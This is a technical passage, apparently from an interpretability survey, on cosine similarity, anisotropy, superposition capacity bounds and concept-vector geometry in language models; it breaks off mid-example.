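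Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, drew attention to this effect by measuring cosines between randomly chosen words in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo. In GPT-2, the average cosine was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. More recent measurements of the mean agree. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations for each token type and compares these averages with the overall mean. In GPT-2, their typical distance from the overall mean was about 0.8 times the mean's length in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. By the formula, these ratios give cosines of about 0.61 and 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the ratio was 0.6–0.7, which gives cosines of 0.67–0.74. These cosines are rough because averaging by token type removes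 the variation between different uses of the same token.

There is no standard value to subtract, because models differ. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average cosines between the last hidden states of different prompts of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A cosine of 0.5 would be well above average in the first two and well below it in the third. Even within one model, the value depends on which vectors are compared. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, a language model that keeps a running memory state instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, it found an average cosine of 0.9999 between the final memory states, but 0.453 between averages of the token outputs.

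*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that averaging over tokens strengthens the effect. An average over n tokens keeps the mean μ in full, but deviations from it shrink by a factor of √n if they are independent. If single tokens have an average cosine of 0.5, ten-token averages then have a cosine of 0.91. Two long texts with nothing in common can therefore look more alike than two short ones.

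### A few coordinates can decide the cosine

The cosine is a sum of d contributions, one from each coordinate. *Axis Tour* (2024) states that the 1/√d law requires that no single product xᵢyᵢ dominate the sum. Suppose we set the same coordinate to 100 in two unrelated 4,096-dimensional Gaussian activations of length 64. Their cosine rises from about 0 to 0.71, although the other coordinates have not changed.

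Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine similarity into contributions from each coordinate for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all 768 wide, using 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate supplied about 99% or more of the average cosine. At the last layer, that coordinate had an average value of 180, while the rest averaged about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Its square is about 32,400, while the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 460.

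A coordinate with a large constant value would raise every cosine by a similar amount without changing their ranking, so Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the dominant coordinates and checked whether the same pairs still looked similar. In BERT's eleventh layer, after they removed one coordinate, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, after they removed three, the new cosines explained 23%. In the earlier layers, no small group of coordinates had such a large effect. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero did not affect the model's predictions as much as those coordinates affected the cosine, so a cosine can mostly reflect coordinates that matter little to the output.

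Larger models have the same feature in a more extreme form. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few very large entries that stay in the same positions across most of the middle layers. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises evidence that they act as fixed bias terms. They occur only on certain tokens, so including or leaving out those tokens can substantially change a sample's average cosine.

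*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these large entries to the MLP of one layer, after which the residual stream carries them forward. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that a single coordinate of that MLP's input controls whether they appear. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalisation then turns the affected tokens into nearly the same vector, whatever the text. The entries are also hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate protected channel for their answers, and the large entries reappeared in that channel.

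Researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect of training. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) list several proposed causes, including rare tokens, the training objective and self-attention. They also argue that the structure of language favours a few dominant directions. On that view, some anisotropy is useful, and removing it may remove information.

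### Concept directions and high-variance directions

Concept vectors need not be distributed like activations. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for 27 word-level concepts, such as male/female and country/capital, in 17 open models. They ranked directions by how much the rows of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token, vary along them. Starting with the highest-variance direction, they added directions until these covered half of a concept vector's squared length. On average, those directions held 93% of the matrix's variance, compared with 76% for random vectors.

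The concept vectors therefore lean towards low-variance directions, but not in every model. In Mistral-7B the figure is 91% for concept vectors and 79% for random vectors, and in Gemma-2-9b it is 93% and 85%. In Llama-3.2-3B both are 77%, and in OLMoE-1B-7B the concept vectors have the lower figure, 62% against 74%.

Acharya and colleagues also use a second score, which is 0 when a vector's squared length follows the variance exactly, and report that it is negative in all 17 models. Random vectors also score below zero, so zero is the wrong comparison. In Qwen2.5-3B, random vectors average −0.175. The difference-in-means vectors are clearly lower, at −0.272, but the probe vectors, at −0.185, are barely distinguishable from random ones. Because the result concerns the variance of the unembedding matrix, it also doesn't settle how much activations vary along a concept vector.

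### Centring, rescaling and whitening

*Centring* subtracts the mean from every activation. This removes the shared component, so unrelated activations have an average cosine of about 0, but it leaves Σ and the effective dimension unchanged. It also leaves a difference-in-means vector unchanged, because the mean cancels in the subtraction. The centre has to be the actual mean. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measured angles from a sparse autoencoder's bias vector instead, and the average cosine between activations was still 0.42. Centring a small set on its own mean tends to make the average cosine negative, because the centred vectors sum to zero. For three centred vectors of equal length, the average cosine is always −0.5.

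A stronger version also deletes the top few principal components, which in word vectors mostly encode word frequency. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) credits this version to Mu and Viswanath.

*Rescaling*, or standardising, centres each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation. This stops a single large coordinate from dominating the cosine, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. Rescaling does not remove correlations between coordinates, so two coordinates with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 still have an effective dimension of 1.1 afterwards.

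*Whitening* removes the correlations as well. After centring, it divides the component along each principal direction by its standard deviation, which gives every direction variance 1 and raises D to the full width. The inner product becomes the sum of xᵢyᵢ/λᵢ, and *Extraction and Integration of Genetic Networks from Short-Profile Omic Data Sets* calls the corresponding cosine the Mahalanobis cosine. Whitening can change angles substantially. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the variances along the two axes are 100 and 1, whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

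Whitening divides by small eigenvalues, so it magnifies the directions that the data determine least well. With too few vectors, the cosines after whitening no longer depend on the data. If n linearly independent vectors are whitened using their own covariance, every pair has a cosine of exactly −1/(n − 1), so a thousand activations in 4,096 dimensions would all look almost perfectly orthogonal. Some researchers whiten concept vectors to argue that they are orthogonal, which is a disputed practice, but they usually take the covariance from a much larger set.

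### The inner product is part of the claim

Each of these operations amounts to choosing a different inner product or origin, and a model's training does not always favour one choice. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for a simple recommender system, which predicts a user's interest in an item from the inner product of the user's vector and the item's vector. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 in all the item vectors and dividing it by 10 in all the user vectors leaves every prediction the same. But the item vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.98.

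Whether training removes this freedom to rescale depends on the penalty used to keep the weights small. If the penalty applies to the product of the two weight matrices, any rescaling is equally good, and in the full-rank case one valid solution makes every pair of different items perpendicular. If separate penalties apply to the user and item vectors, the solution is unique up to rotation, which does not change cosines. Steck and colleagues add that even a unique cosine may not be the best measure of similarity in meaning. They expect deep networks to have similar problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

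*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective causes the arbitrariness and that it disappears if training constrains all vectors to length 1. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends instead that researchers rely on quantities that stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates.

Many transformers divide each residual stream activation by its overall size before passing it to a block. Rotating the coordinates preserves that size, but stretching one of them changes it, so the coordinates can't be rescaled freely. This is some reason to use the ordinary inner product. But each block then multiplies the result by learned matrices, so two concept vectors that are perpendicular in the stream need not be perpendicular in what the block computes. A claim that two concepts are orthogonal is therefore incomplete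 unless the researcher specifies the inner product and the centre.

### Building a chance level from the data

Instead of correcting the isotropic formula, a researcher can generate random comparisons from the model's own activations.

Shuffling the labels, as the control task does for probes, also works for difference-in-means vectors. The researcher recomputes the vector for several hundred random assignments of the labels. With n independent examples in each group, a shuffled difference in means has covariance of about 2Σ/n. Two such vectors from separate datasets have cosines of typical size 1/√D, and shuffling gives this chance level without an estimate of D. The method accounts for the sample size, the covariance and any clusters in the data, but it shows only that the labels matter, not why. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, the real vector will beat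 the shuffled ones even if it encodes only length. Tokens from the same text should keep a common label during shuffling, because treating them as independent makes the chance level too low.

*Random differences between real activations* come from pairs of unrelated inputs. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the mean but keeps whatever clusters or sparse combinations of features the model produces. A vector that stands out from these differences reflects more than an arbitrary change of content. Acharya and colleagues used the equivalent baseline for unembedding rows. On their second score, differences between random token pairs averaged about −0.10, and those between concept pairs about +0.07. This baseline is imperfect because one random difference mixes many features, possibly including the one under study, while a difference in means averages out most of the other features.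 The pairs also need to be disjoint. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₃ have an average cosine of about 0.5 because they share x₁.

*Random vectors with matched covariance* are drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* estimates both from 32,000 real activations. These vectors match the activations' shared mean and effective dimension, and a researcher can draw as many as needed. They miss any structure beyond the mean and covariance, such as clusters, curved shapes and features that are usually absent. Their accuracy also depends on how well the covariance is estimated.

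The choice of random baseline can reverse a conclusion. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed a model's next-token predictions much more than isotropic noise of the same size did, which made the reconstruction errors look unusually harmful. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added vectors to the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 6 and measured how much the predictions changed over about two million tokens. They found that differences between two covariance-matched random vectors also changed the predictions more than isotropic noise did. Compared with these differences, the reconstruction errors no longer looked abnormal, although how closely the two agreed varied by layer.

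They also found a flaw in an earlier comparison, which had moved each activation towards another one. The direction of that move is the other activation minus the original, so part of the effect came from erasing the original. With the original left out, real differences and covariance-matched ones had almost the same average effect, which suggests that the covariance captured most of what mattered for this measurement. The autoencoders' individual dictionary vectors all had more effect than isotropic directions, but only some had more effect than covariance-matched ones.

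## How many features fit in one layer

Superposition requires room for more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues support this by citing the fact that an n-dimensional space holds on the order of exp(n) almost orthogonal vectors. This is true for a fixed tolerance and a large enough n, but it only counts directions. A model also has to read the features along those directions, usually while many other features are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven quantities that researchers use when they discuss capacity, and a large value for one does not imply a large value for another.

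### Counting directions

Suppose we draw n random unit vectors in d dimensions and want every cosine to stay between −ε and ε. Each pair fails with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/2), and there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of failures is at most n²exp(−dε²/2). This is below 1 whenever n is smaller than

exp(dε²/4)

A set of that size with no failing pair must therefore exist. The formula gives these counts:

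| Tolerance ε | d = 768 | d = 4,096 | d = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 13 | 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 28,000 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 0.2 | 2,200 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁵³ |

The number of random vectors that fit is extremely sensitive to the tolerance ε. In 4,096 dimensions, lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the count from 6 × 10¹⁷ to 13, even though the space can hold 4,096 exactly perpendicular vectors. At this width, random vectors outnumber perpendicular ones only if ε is above about 0.09.

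In a popular illustration of superposition, a vast number of random vectors fit in the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3, with every pair at an angle between 89° and 91°. The cosine of 89° is 0.0175, and for this tolerance the formula gives 2 or 3 vectors. About 1 random pair in 19 falls outside the range, so a random set of ten vectors, which has 45 pairs, will probably contain at least one such pair.

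The formula is pessimistic because it requires every pair to pass in the first draw. If we draw more vectors and discard one from each failing pair, the exponent doubles, and at least exp(dε²/2)/4 vectors remain. For ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096, this raises the lower bound from 28,000 to about 200 million, but it makes no useful difference at 89°.

Structured sets can do far better than random ones. Their limit is the *Welch bound*, which says that among n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the largest cosine in absolute value is at least

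√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

As n grows, this approaches 1/√d, so the number of vectors cannot grow exponentially when the tolerance is below 1/√d. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01 and d = 4,096, no arrangement has more than 6,937 vectors.

A great many vectors can fit when cosines of up to 1/√d are allowed. *Mutually unbiased bases* are sets of d perpendicular vectors, chosen so that any two vectors from different sets have a cosine of exactly 1/√d or −1/√d. When d is a power of 4, as 4,096 is, d/2 + 1 such sets exist. For d = 4,096, that gives 2,049 sets and about 8.4 million vectors, with no cosine larger than 1/64 in absolute value. Splitting 12,288 dimensions into three perpendicular blocks of 4,096 gives about 25 million vectors, with every angle between 89.1° and 90.9°. The popular picture is right that this many vectors can fit, but random vectors would not stay within these limits, so a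 model would have to learn a suitable arrangement.

### Reading one feature while others are active

Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, and their representation vectors are random unit vectors. When we read one feature with its own vector, every other active feature adds an error of typical size 1/√d with a random sign. These errors partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of

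√(k/d)

as Svozil notes. With k = 100 and d = 4,096, the error is 0.16, which seems small next to a true reading of 1.

But if the model stores a million features, nearly all of them are inactive and should read 0. The largest false reading among m inactive features is near

√(2k ln m / d)

which is 0.82 in this example. A threshold of 0.5 would detect almost all of the 100 active features, along with about 690 inactive ones. With only 10 active features, the typical error falls to 0.05 and the largest false reading to 0.26, so the same threshold makes almost no mistakes. Keeping the largest false reading below 0.5 requires d to be at least about 8k ln m. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this allows about 37 to be active at once.

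This limit comes from reading the features with inner products, not from how much information the layer can hold. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes 1,468 bits, so 4,096 numbers could store that even at one bit each.

The same readout can look useless when it is scored by how much variance it explains. Shi and colleagues show that if m features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear readout from d dimensions explains at most a fraction d/m of that variance on average. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this limit is 0.4%, however sparse the features are. Yet when 10 features are active, a threshold on the same readings separates active from inactive features almost perfectly. Each feature is zero in nearly every text, so its variance is tiny, and errors of 0.05 in all those texts produce a mean squared error much larger than that variance. The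 threshold removes these errors. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a low score for a linear probe does not show that the feature is absent.

### What a guarantee for every input costs

These calculations assume that the active features are unrelated to the feature being read. Choosing the 100 active features to interfere as much as possible with one absent feature could raise its reading from a typical 0.16 to about 6. Eight features chosen this way would be enough to raise it above 0.5.

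Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be to rule this out. They require every feature's reading to be within ε of its true strength, for every input with at most k active features whose strengths lie between −1 and 1. The required width depends on the kind of readout.

If any readout is allowed, recovering the feature strengths is a problem in *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements. Many lists of strengths produce the same activation, and basis pursuit picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For suitable representation vectors, this exactly recovers the true strengths when d is of order k log(m/k). With k = 100 and m = 1,000,000, k ln(m/k) is about 921, and the required d is a constant multiple of that. Basis pursuit is nonlinear and solves an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a neuron takes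 one inner product and applies a simple function to it.

Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout of m features, with k active at once, needs a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that a width of order k² log m is enough. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the width if k is fixed. But doubling the number of active features requires roughly four times the width, compared with about twice for basis pursuit.

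The proof that the larger width is enough uses random vectors for both storing and reading. If every pair has a cosine below ε/k in absolute value, k active features can shift a reading by at most k × ε/k = ε. The argument above for counting directions shows that m such vectors exist when d is about 4k² ln m / ε².

This guarantee is weak at realistic widths. With ε = 0.5 and d = 4,096, it covers a million features only if at most 4 are active at once. With 100 active, it requires 2.2 million dimensions, even though a million would be enough to give every feature its own dimension.

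The proof that a linear readout cannot do much better has four steps:

1. Make an m × m table whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Because every response passes through d numbers, the table's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d.
2. A theorem by Noga Alon says that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k.
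3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, says that if every group of this size contains an interfering pair, there must be many such pairs overall. There are enough that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of these responses have the same sign. Activating those k features together produces an error above ε, which contradicts the requirement.

Adding a bias and a non-decreasing activation function, as in a typical neuron, does not improve the order of the bound. The lower bound applies only when ε > k^1.5 × √5/√m. With k = 100 and ε = 0.5, this requires more than 20 million features. Garg and colleagues consider the condition minor because they are mainly interested in k no larger than the order of log m.

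| Readout | Requirement | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | Exact recovery for every input | Order k log(m/k) |
| Linear, random directions | Errors below 0.5 on a typical input | About 8k ln m |
| Linear, best directions | Small errors on every input | Between order (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m |

The quadratic scaling therefore comes from requiring a linear readout to work for every input. Text is not adversarial, but the features it activates are not random, since a passage about a hospital activates many related features at once. If their vectors point in similar directions, the errors add up instead of cancelling. Training can reduce this problem by moving the vectors of features that need to be read together further apart. Neither the typical case nor the worst case therefore determines how many features a language model can use.

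A model also doesn't need to read all its features in one step. Garg and colleagues point out that a following layer with a few thousand neurons applies only a few thousand probes, far fewer than the features the activation could hold.

### Representation vectors and probe vectors

The table in the proof compares probes with representation vectors, so the representation vectors do not need to be nearly orthogonal to each other. Suppose the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. The "cat" probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "happy", and the "happy" probe (0, 1.25) gives 0 and 1, so the two probes read both features perfectly. Using the "cat" representation vector as the probe would add 0.6 to the reading whenever "happy" was active.

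Garg and colleagues show how far this can go. They start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and two further ones, p and q, then define

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq

Because p and q are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the cᵢ, the response of probe bᵢ to feature aⱼ is still close to cᵢ·cⱼ. With λ = 3, the cosine between any two representation vectors is about 0.9, but the features are still readable. The cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector is only about 0.1.

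This arrangement requires long vectors, here of length √10, and a longer probe also amplifies any noise in the activation. If all representation and probe vectors have length 1, then as the permitted error approaches 0, each feature's representation vector and probe vector must approach each other, and the vectors of different features must approach perpendicular.

High cosines between representation vectors therefore do not show that a model confuses the features. The distinction also explains why a sparse autoencoder can have different encoder and decoder vectors for the same feature. The encoder vector reads the feature and the decoder vector writes it, so neither has to be the feature's one "true" direction.

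### The toy model of superposition

Random constructions show what is possible. To see what training does, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model that compresses a list x of feature strengths into a shorter activation Wx, then reconstructs the list as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training sets the matrix W and the bias b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

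Two features in one dimension show why sparsity and ReLU matter. The network can give them opposite directions, +1 and −1. If only the first is active, the readout for the second is negative and ReLU sets it to 0. This fails only when both are active and cancel out. Shi and colleagues work through a version with strengths of 0 or 1. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, the ReLU readout explains about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are.

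Three features can share a plane at angles of 120°. If only one is active, the other two readings are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and the reconstruction is exact. But if all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Good separation between pairs of features doesn't guarantee that a readout can tell sums of several features apart.

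Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature receives with

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the feature's vector, ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has Dᵢ = 1. In the trained networks, the values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Many of these shapes occupied mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features in one did not interfere with features in another.

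The fractions also added up to roughly the number of dimensions, d, but this is weak evidence of efficient packing, because random unit vectors give a total of about 0.91d when there are ten times as many features as dimensions. The clusters must come from training, since random vectors would not produce them. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks.

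### Evidence that trained packing is not random

The regular shapes appear when the features are independent and equally important. Correlated features are arranged differently. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, features that occur together were perpendicular when there was enough room, side by side when there was less, and merged into one direction when there was less still. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions, where their interference does no harm.

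In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. With 200 dimensions, the learned vectors formed clusters of related words. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights.

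Prieto and colleagues explain this by comparing two ways to store the words. If the network uses ReLU to remove interference, each vector needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If it keeps only the main patterns of correlation, the squared weights add up to the number of dimensions, which is far smaller. Weight decay and a narrow layer both favour the second method. Interference can then help, since "December" raises the reading of "Christmas", which often appears in the same passage.

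*Spectral Superposition* distinguishes such structural interference, which reflects relationships in the data, from incidental interference. Correlations in the inputs also make separately trained networks arrange their vectors more similarly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks for each setting, measured the cosines between class vectors in each network, and compared them across networks. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the cosines had a correlation of 0.17 between networks when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 when the inputs shared a global pattern of correlation.

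Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the positions of feature vectors contain information that superposition doesn't explain. If superposition were the full explanation, someone with a complete list of a model's features and the texts on which each is active could choose any nearly orthogonal arrangement of them, and it should work equally well. But the days of the week lie on a circle in order, and sparse autoencoders of different sizes often split a broad feature into related narrower ones. The post suggests that researchers may need to explain such cases one by one, add a theory of feature positions to superposition, or replace superposition.

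Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct lists of words, and it arranged the months in a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. Superposition with correlated features therefore accounts for the circle in this network, which weakens it as an example. But language models may have other reasons to arrange features this way, such as using the circle to calculate dates.

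Different language models may also share some of their interference. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They examined 459,229 pairs of features that had a cosine above 0.4 but unrelated descriptions, and that had a similar pair in the other model. Two language models looked for a less obvious connection within each pair, and at least one found a plausible connection in 27.7% of cases. In another test, a language model judge compared an interfering pair with a pair that had much less interference but equally similar descriptions. It chose the interfering pair as more related 64.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

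On a conference slide, Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models "is NOT random". The individual cosines support this, since 0.4 is 11 standard deviations from zero for isotropic vectors in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. The number of pairs shared between models is harder to interpret, because a dictionary of 32,768 features contains 537 million pairs and the criterion for a match was loose, so many matches could arise by chance. Repeating the search after shuffling the features' descriptions in one model would show how many matches to expect by chance. The effects of the shared pairs carried over to larger models for some kinds of feature, such as locations, but not clearly for others.

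### Can we estimate a real model's capacity?

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) tries to calculate the direction count for each model. The method requires a value for ε, the overlap the model tolerates. Guha sets ε to the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, this gives ε = 0.0645.

A formula fitted to random vectors then allows only 277 directions at this tolerance, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concludes that training packs vectors much more efficiently than chance, and fits a new formula to sets of vectors that a computer had optimised to keep their largest cosine small:

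n ≤ d × exp(dε²/1.29)

A version with more parameters gives Llama 2 7B a capacity of about 40 million directions.

The comparison with 277 does not support that conclusion, because the formula for random vectors requires every cosine to be below ε, and setting ε at two standard deviations leaves some pairs above it. If the cosines are roughly normal, about 12 million pairs of Llama 2 tokens exceed 0.0645. Random embeddings would fail the same test. Their cosines have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so ε would be 2/√d, and the formula would allow only about 4 vectors at any width. In 4,096 dimensions, that ε is 0.031, about half the value for Llama 2, so the trained embeddings are less orthogonal than random ones.

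The optimisation experiment is more informative. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the fitted formula gives a largest cosine of 0.025, compared with about 0.10 for random vectors and a Welch bound of 0.015. Optimising the vectors can therefore greatly reduce interference. But the experiment used at most 32,000 vectors, so the capacity estimate of 40 million extrapolates more than a thousandfold. Guha's simpler formula fits the same data almost as well, yet it gives about 2 billion directions for Llama 2 7B.

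Guha applied the method to dozens of models and found two groups. ε is below 0.1 in one group and above 0.2 in the other, where the capacities become so large that Guha calls them indeterminate. Most models in the second group use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token. Their embeddings also have average cosines well above 0, which suggests a large shared component. Such a component raises ε, and therefore the estimated capacity, without making any features easier to read.

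Guha acknowledges that the threshold is a heuristic, that features may not follow the geometry of embeddings, and that the absolute values are unreliable. Guha proposes using the estimates to compare models, but this is doubtful too. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, but their values of ε are 0.100 and 0.044, and their estimated capacities differ by a factor of nearly 200 million. Embeddings are also a poor guide to how much interference a model tolerates, because only one token's embedding enters the residual stream at each position, whereas many features can be active there at once.

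## When concept directions turn out to be orthogonal

A layer can contain a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, so two unrelated directions will usually be nearly perpendicular by chance. Researchers still report orthogonality as a finding about how a model organises particular concepts. One such report, about hierarchies such as animal and mammal, led to a dispute over which of its results random vectors would also have produced.

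### An inner product chosen to separate concepts

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) studies a model's last step, which scores each token by taking the inner product of the final activation with that token's unembedding vector. The paper defines a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male/female. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English/French and male/female are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

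Training does not determine the angles between these concept vectors, because a change of coordinates can alter those angles without affecting any prediction. Park and colleagues therefore look for a *causal inner product*, under which separable concepts are orthogonal.

Let γ_W and γ_Z be the concept vectors for two separable concepts, and let the inner product be γ_WᵀMγ_Z for some matrix M. Park and colleagues prove that, under a causal inner product, Mγ_W is the vector that shifts concept W when added to the final activation. They then assume that the scores of words along Mγ_W and Mγ_Z are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, this means that

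γ_WᵀMΣMγ_Z = 0

Setting M = Σ⁻¹ turns the left side into γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z, so the condition becomes orthogonality under this inner product. Using it is the same as whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking ordinary inner products.

The inner product is chosen to make separable concepts orthogonal, so finding afterwards that they are orthogonal partly tests the assumption about correlations. The definition also covers only concepts that single words can express. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that it is unclear how to apply the definition to sycophancy or truthfulness, and that a pair such as "king" and "queen" could also stand for two ranks of playing card.

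### Hierarchies in Gemma-2B

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to concepts without natural opposites, such as "is an animal". Adding the animal vector to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "parrot". This requires every animal word to have the same inner product with the animal vector. The average mammal word and the average animal word then also have the same inner product with it, so their difference is perpendicular to the animal vector.

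For example, suppose animal is (1, 0, 0), mammal is (1, 1, 0) and bird is (1, 0, 1). The animal vector is orthogonal to the differences mammal − animal, which is (0, 1, 0), and mammal − bird, which is (0, 1, −1). It is not orthogonal to the mammal vector, since their cosine is 0.71. Mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.5 because they share the animal component.

Park and colleagues tested the prediction in Gemma-2B, a language model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They took word classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept the 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each class vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the words in the class have a high average score and little spread. The cosine between a parent's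 vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy when they centred and whitened the unembedding vectors, but not when they only centred them.

They also report that the members of a category form a *simplex*, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron to k points spanning k − 1 dimensions. Mammal, bird and fish, for instance, form a triangle.

### Emotions, nonsense and untrained weights

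Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on sets of words that should not show this structure. One set contained emotion words grouped under headings such as joy, sadness and anger, and another contained five nonsense categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". They also replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with an untrained, random one. In each case the plots looked much like those for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed simplices.

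The simplices are the easiest result to explain, because any k points in general position form a simplex if the space has at least k − 1 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues add that a further random vector almost never falls inside it. A failure to form a simplex would be more informative, as when the seven weekdays lie on a circle in a plane instead of spanning six dimensions as seven random points would.

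The plots of orthogonality have a similar weakness. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* observed that the mammal words help determine both the animal vector and the mammal vector, so they will score high on both whatever the words mean. The reader added that the code seems to remove the animal component from the mammal vector before using what remains as the vertical axis. If so, the plotting procedure creates the right angle between the axes.

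The emotion test is less damaging to Park and colleagues' theory than it first appears. Golechha and colleagues expected joy words to have negative scores on the sadness vector, because joy and sadness are opposites, but the scores were spread around zero. The theory predicts a score of zero for every word outside a class, including its opposites. Golechha and colleagues object that this would make it impossible to steer in both directions, since subtracting the sadness vector would not add joy. In the theory, however, steering between the two emotions uses the difference between the joy and sadness vectors.

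### The "blegg" example

To explain why invented categories pass the test, Golechha and colleagues describe a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. Whitening can make the six token vectors perpendicular and equally long, whatever they were before. Now call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). If each token vector has length 1 and each class vector is the average of its tokens, then

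- blegg = (a + b + c)/3, rube = (d + e + f)/3, lant = a and nant = b
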